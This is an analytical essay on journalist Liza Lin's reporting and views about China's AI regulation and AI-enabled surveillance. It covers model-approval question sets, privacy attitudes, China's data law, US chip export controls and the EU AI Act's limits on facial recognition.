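Lin's July 2024 story, *China Puts Power of State Behind AI—and Risks Strangling It*, looked at what companies had to do in return for the state's help. Most generative AI models need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before public release. People familiar with the matter told Lin that a company must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives safe answers, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. The company must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline to answer, about half of them political.

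The low figures work out to about 2,500 political questions for a single model. These numbers show the work involved much more clearly than a general statement that China censors chatbots. But the ranges are wide, and Lin's sources may have been describing what different companies submitted rather than one fixed standard.

A later Journal story, quoted in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, reported that Chinese authorities had removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content in a three-month campaign and added AI to the national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. People familiar with the government's thinking said it didn't want to regulate so heavily that China fell behind the United States.

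So far it seems to have avoided that. Chinese AI has advanced quickly since 2024, though the controls may have slowed it down. The risk in Lin's headline was real, but state support and the companies' own work have so far outweighed it.

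## What does Lin think should be done about AI-enabled surveillance?

Lin has given her opinions on surveillance mainly in interviews about *Surveillance State* between September 2022 and August 2023. In September 2022 she told Barboza that state surveillance can be seductive or terrifying, depending on who and where you are, and that everyone has to weigh privacy against national security and convenience. She didn't call for a ban. Most of her proposals assume that the cameras will stay, and are about who supplies them and who checks how the police use them.

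### Privacy and awareness

Lin rejects the idea that Chinese people naturally care less about privacy. Nobody likes to be watched, she told Kuo on The China Project podcast in September 2022. She thinks the difference is awareness. Americans have discussed a right to privacy since the 1890s, when the lawyer Louis Brandeis helped define it, but Chinese people have started thinking about it only in the last couple of decades. Interest grew when home cameras became cheap, at 80 to 100 yuan each, and people began using apps that leave a trail of data.

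She also linked concern for privacy to income, saying that the people who value it most live in China's biggest cities, while someone worried about food or the next pay packet hardly thinks about it.

Chin agreed that people feel the same unease once they know someone is watching. In Gaslit Nation's August 2023 interview *Chinese Surveillance*, Lin said that most Chinese people she and Chin first spoke to believed they had nothing to fear if they did nothing wrong. Chin had heard an American say the same thing in a security queue at a New York airport.

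Survey research supports Lin's view about awareness more strongly than her view about income. Much of it concerns social credit, a loose collection of government blacklists and ratings for people and companies that break rules, for example by not paying a court debt. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu Xu, Genia Kostka and Xun Cao described an experiment with 750 Chinese college students. Those who learned how the government could use social credit for repression supported it less, as we would expect if Lin is right about awareness.

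But Kostka's earlier survey, *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019), found the strongest approval among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. They mostly saw social credit as a source of benefits and a way to make business more honest. So people with the time to think about privacy may still decide it matters less than what they get in return.

In *Between Security and Convenience* (2021), Kostka, Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel also compared attitudes to facial recognition in four countries. Acceptance was highest in China and lowest in Germany, with Britain and the United States in between. This doesn't refute Lin, since people can accept a camera without liking it, and people in China have reason to be careful when answering questions about the state. Online surveys also miss many of the poor and rural people she had in mind.

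In November 2022 Lin told Chan that most people she and Chin had talked to seemed happy with the surveillance until the Omicron variant of Covid arrived and the government began using the technology to enforce mass lockdowns. In NüVoices' *A Conversation with Liza Lin on Digital Surveillance in China* (2023), a podcast from February of that year, she said that in 2017 or 2018 she would have called Xinjiang the true surveillance state, but that the term now fitted all of China. However, she and Chin had written in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Josh Chin and Liza Lin* (2022) that police still tracked Han Chinese, the country's majority, less intensively than Uyghurs.

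Chin offered a different reason for people to change their minds. He described city residents who are comfortable with the cameras until the government demolishes their homes and pays them less than the market price. When they protest, the police use the same systems against them. That explanation fits the pandemic better than income does, because the lockdowns angered people in rich cities such as Shanghai.

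### A privacy law with an exception for the state

Lin sees China's Personal Information Protection Law, passed in 2021, as a practical response to public anger over repeated data leaks by phone companies, internet firms and banks. She told Kuo that the Communist Party faces no elections but still has to avoid large protests. Kuo mentioned another explanation that could also be true. The technology policy researcher Kendra Schaefer argued that China was making data secure so that companies could trade it.

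Lin gave China credit for the law and noted that not every country has one. She said it stops practices such as estate agents scanning showroom visitors' faces to decide how to sell them a flat, and makes government agencies answer for leaks. But she criticised it for leaving state security agencies free to take whatever data they want, without having to disclose what they take or when.

Her claim about leaks is the most doubtful part of her argument. In the same interview, she said someone had recently offered to sell data on a billion people, taken from an unsecured Shanghai police database. State media readily report leaks from companies, but they didn't report that one. Whatever the law requires, the public can hardly hold the police to account for a leak that the domestic press ignores.

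Chin put more stress on the politics. He thought the government had skilfully steered public anger away from itself and towards companies. Lin said something similar to Chan two months later, so she and Chin don't really disagree on this.

China's rules on facial recognition, which took effect in June 2025, follow the same pattern. A business generally can't make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work. Facial recognition cameras in public places remain lawful where public security requires them.

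### What American suppliers should know

Lin is harshest about American companies. In the Gaslit Nation interview she called them "very complicit", because they made a lot of money from the chips and hard drives in Chinese police systems. A year earlier she had told Kuo that it was "a bit of a cop-out" for a company to say it can't know its end customers.

"Complicit" describes some of these companies better than others. Around 2000, Western technology companies showed their products at trade fairs for the Chinese police, and Sun Microsystems sold the police a system that helped them build their first national fingerprint database. A company that sells a whole system to the police knows its customer, but by the time Lin and Chin investigated, American companies mostly supplied components, many of them through resellers. However, Lin told Barboza that many American companies actively marketed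 their chips to the Chinese police, which leaves those companies little excuse.

Lin largely accepted Kuo's objection that general-purpose chips are hard to trace. She said earlier American blacklists were easier to enforce because they mostly covered military equipment and supercomputers, which had few uses.

Kuo then asked whether the aim was to keep every Nvidia graphics chip out of China. Lin was more modest, and wanted companies to check their supply chains and get to know their customers better, and the US government to put more resources into enforcement. She also wanted agreements with allies, because a Chinese surveillance company that can't buy from an American seller can often buy through a middleman in Europe or elsewhere.

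Some gaps existed even when the customer was known, because the US government had left other SenseTime companies off its lists. Lin described this to CBS News in late 2022. The United States had put SenseTime's Beijing subsidiary on the Entity List, but its Shanghai subsidiary could still buy Intel and Nvidia chips. The US Treasury then barred American investment in SenseTime's Hong Kong entity, but the company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange was a different one, registered in the Cayman Islands, and it still had American money in it.

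Smuggling is a better example for Kuo's side. The prize-winning series by Lin, Huang and Woo included a story on an "underground network sneaking Nvidia chips into China", according to the National Press Foundation. A smuggler will lie about the buyer, so even a manufacturer that asks the right questions will fail to catch some of these sales. Lin's proposal should work for large orders and regular distributors, but much less well for sales of a few chips at a time. The new US rule on rented computing also focuses on large amounts.

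It is also unclear how much tighter controls would reduce surveillance. In August 2023 Lin concluded that the chip restrictions had slowed China's AI development. Chinese companies were rationing their best chips, buying on the black market or combining older chips, all of which cost more or worked less well. But police already had hundreds of millions of cameras, and Chinese suppliers have since replaced some of the American parts. Lin told Barboza that another reason for the Entity List was to send a political message that the United States doesn't support what is happening in Xinjiang. A blacklist can do that even if companies find ways around it.

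### Watchdogs and a worldwide standard

Lin's most ambitious proposal is a globally accepted standard for technologies such as AI-enabled cameras. She told Kuo in September 2022 that China wants to be a responsible global player and had taken the direction it did because no such standard existed. She wanted other countries to include China in the discussions and try to bring about change that way.

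Her explanation of China's behaviour is hard to accept in the case of Xinjiang, because China joined the international convention against racial discrimination in 1981 and still singled out Uyghurs. Her point that China cares about its reputation has more support. Chin told Gaslit Nation that foreign attention probably had some effect on the camps, because the government began to release people and close some camps in 2019. He added that nobody can know what would have happened without it.

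Chin saw a different task for democracies, which was to work out what they believe about these technologies. He told CBS News that China already has a simple message: governments should be able to use surveillance however they like. This is also a problem for Lin's proposal, because if China helps write a worldwide standard, it will probably push for one that lets each government decide for itself. Such a standard could make surveillance more respectable without limiting it.

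Lin has also suggested checks that a country can introduce on its own. In August 2023 she said that ideally a watchdog independent of the police would ask them every year how they use these systems and whether the systems work. Where there is no such watchdog, she wants residents to ask why a camera has gone up and how long the police keep the footage. She would also press all social media companies, not only TikTok, to be open about their algorithms. Chin advised Americans to lobby lawmakers for privacy legislation.

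Lin's reasons came from Singapore as well as China, where officials had used health codes to stop a protest. In Singapore, the police used Covid contact-tracing data in a murder investigation, although the government had introduced the system for public health. The public found out after a question in parliament, and Singapore then passed a law that limited police use of the data to serious crimes. The case supports Lin's argument for checks and balances because a question from outside the police led to the limit.

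The European Union has since made some of these checks law. When Chin spoke to Kuo in 2022, he described a draft that would ban real-time surveillance by governments. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, is narrower. Since February 2025 it has banned the police from using live facial recognition and similar systems to identify people at a distance in public places. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of mobile police cameras that look for wanted people in a shopping mall.

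Member states can choose to allow three exceptions. One covers searches for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a copy of the legal text, the others cover imminent threats to life or of terrorism, and suspects in certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance, though Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* allows the police to start without approval in an emergency. Lin wants a similar independent check, but her watchdog would also review whether the systems work.

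The European ban doesn't apply if the police identify people after a significant delay, which usually means after those people are likely to have left the place, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28*. So officers can film a crowd today and identify the people in it next week. Lin told Barboza that surveillance in most of China is "all-seeing in a retrospective sense", because the police can retrace someone's steps after the event. The ban therefore doesn't cover the kind of surveillance she considers most typical of China.

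The AI Act classes delayed identification as high-risk, which brings additional duties. But amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk rules, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the rules on biometrics and law enforcement. The ban on live identification also doesn't cover developing or selling the systems, so it doesn't stop European companies from exporting them.

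A worldwide standard is still far off. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but it lets governments exempt national security, and China took no part in negotiating it. Kuo told Lin in 2022 that he wasn't optimistic, because China and the United States, which lead in the most disruptive technologies, were hardly talking to each other.

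By 2026 the US and Chinese governments were talking a little more. They were considering AI for the agenda of a summit in Beijing that May, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Pekingnology noted that they were later preparing for talks on AI safety in mid-September, the first since President Trump's return to office. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, China's position is that a few nations shouldn't monopolise the governance of AI risks. So China does want the say in governing AI that Lin would give it, but that doesn't mean it would accept limits on its own police.

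Lin does not appear to have spoken publicly about wider AI risks, such as people losing control of advanced systems.
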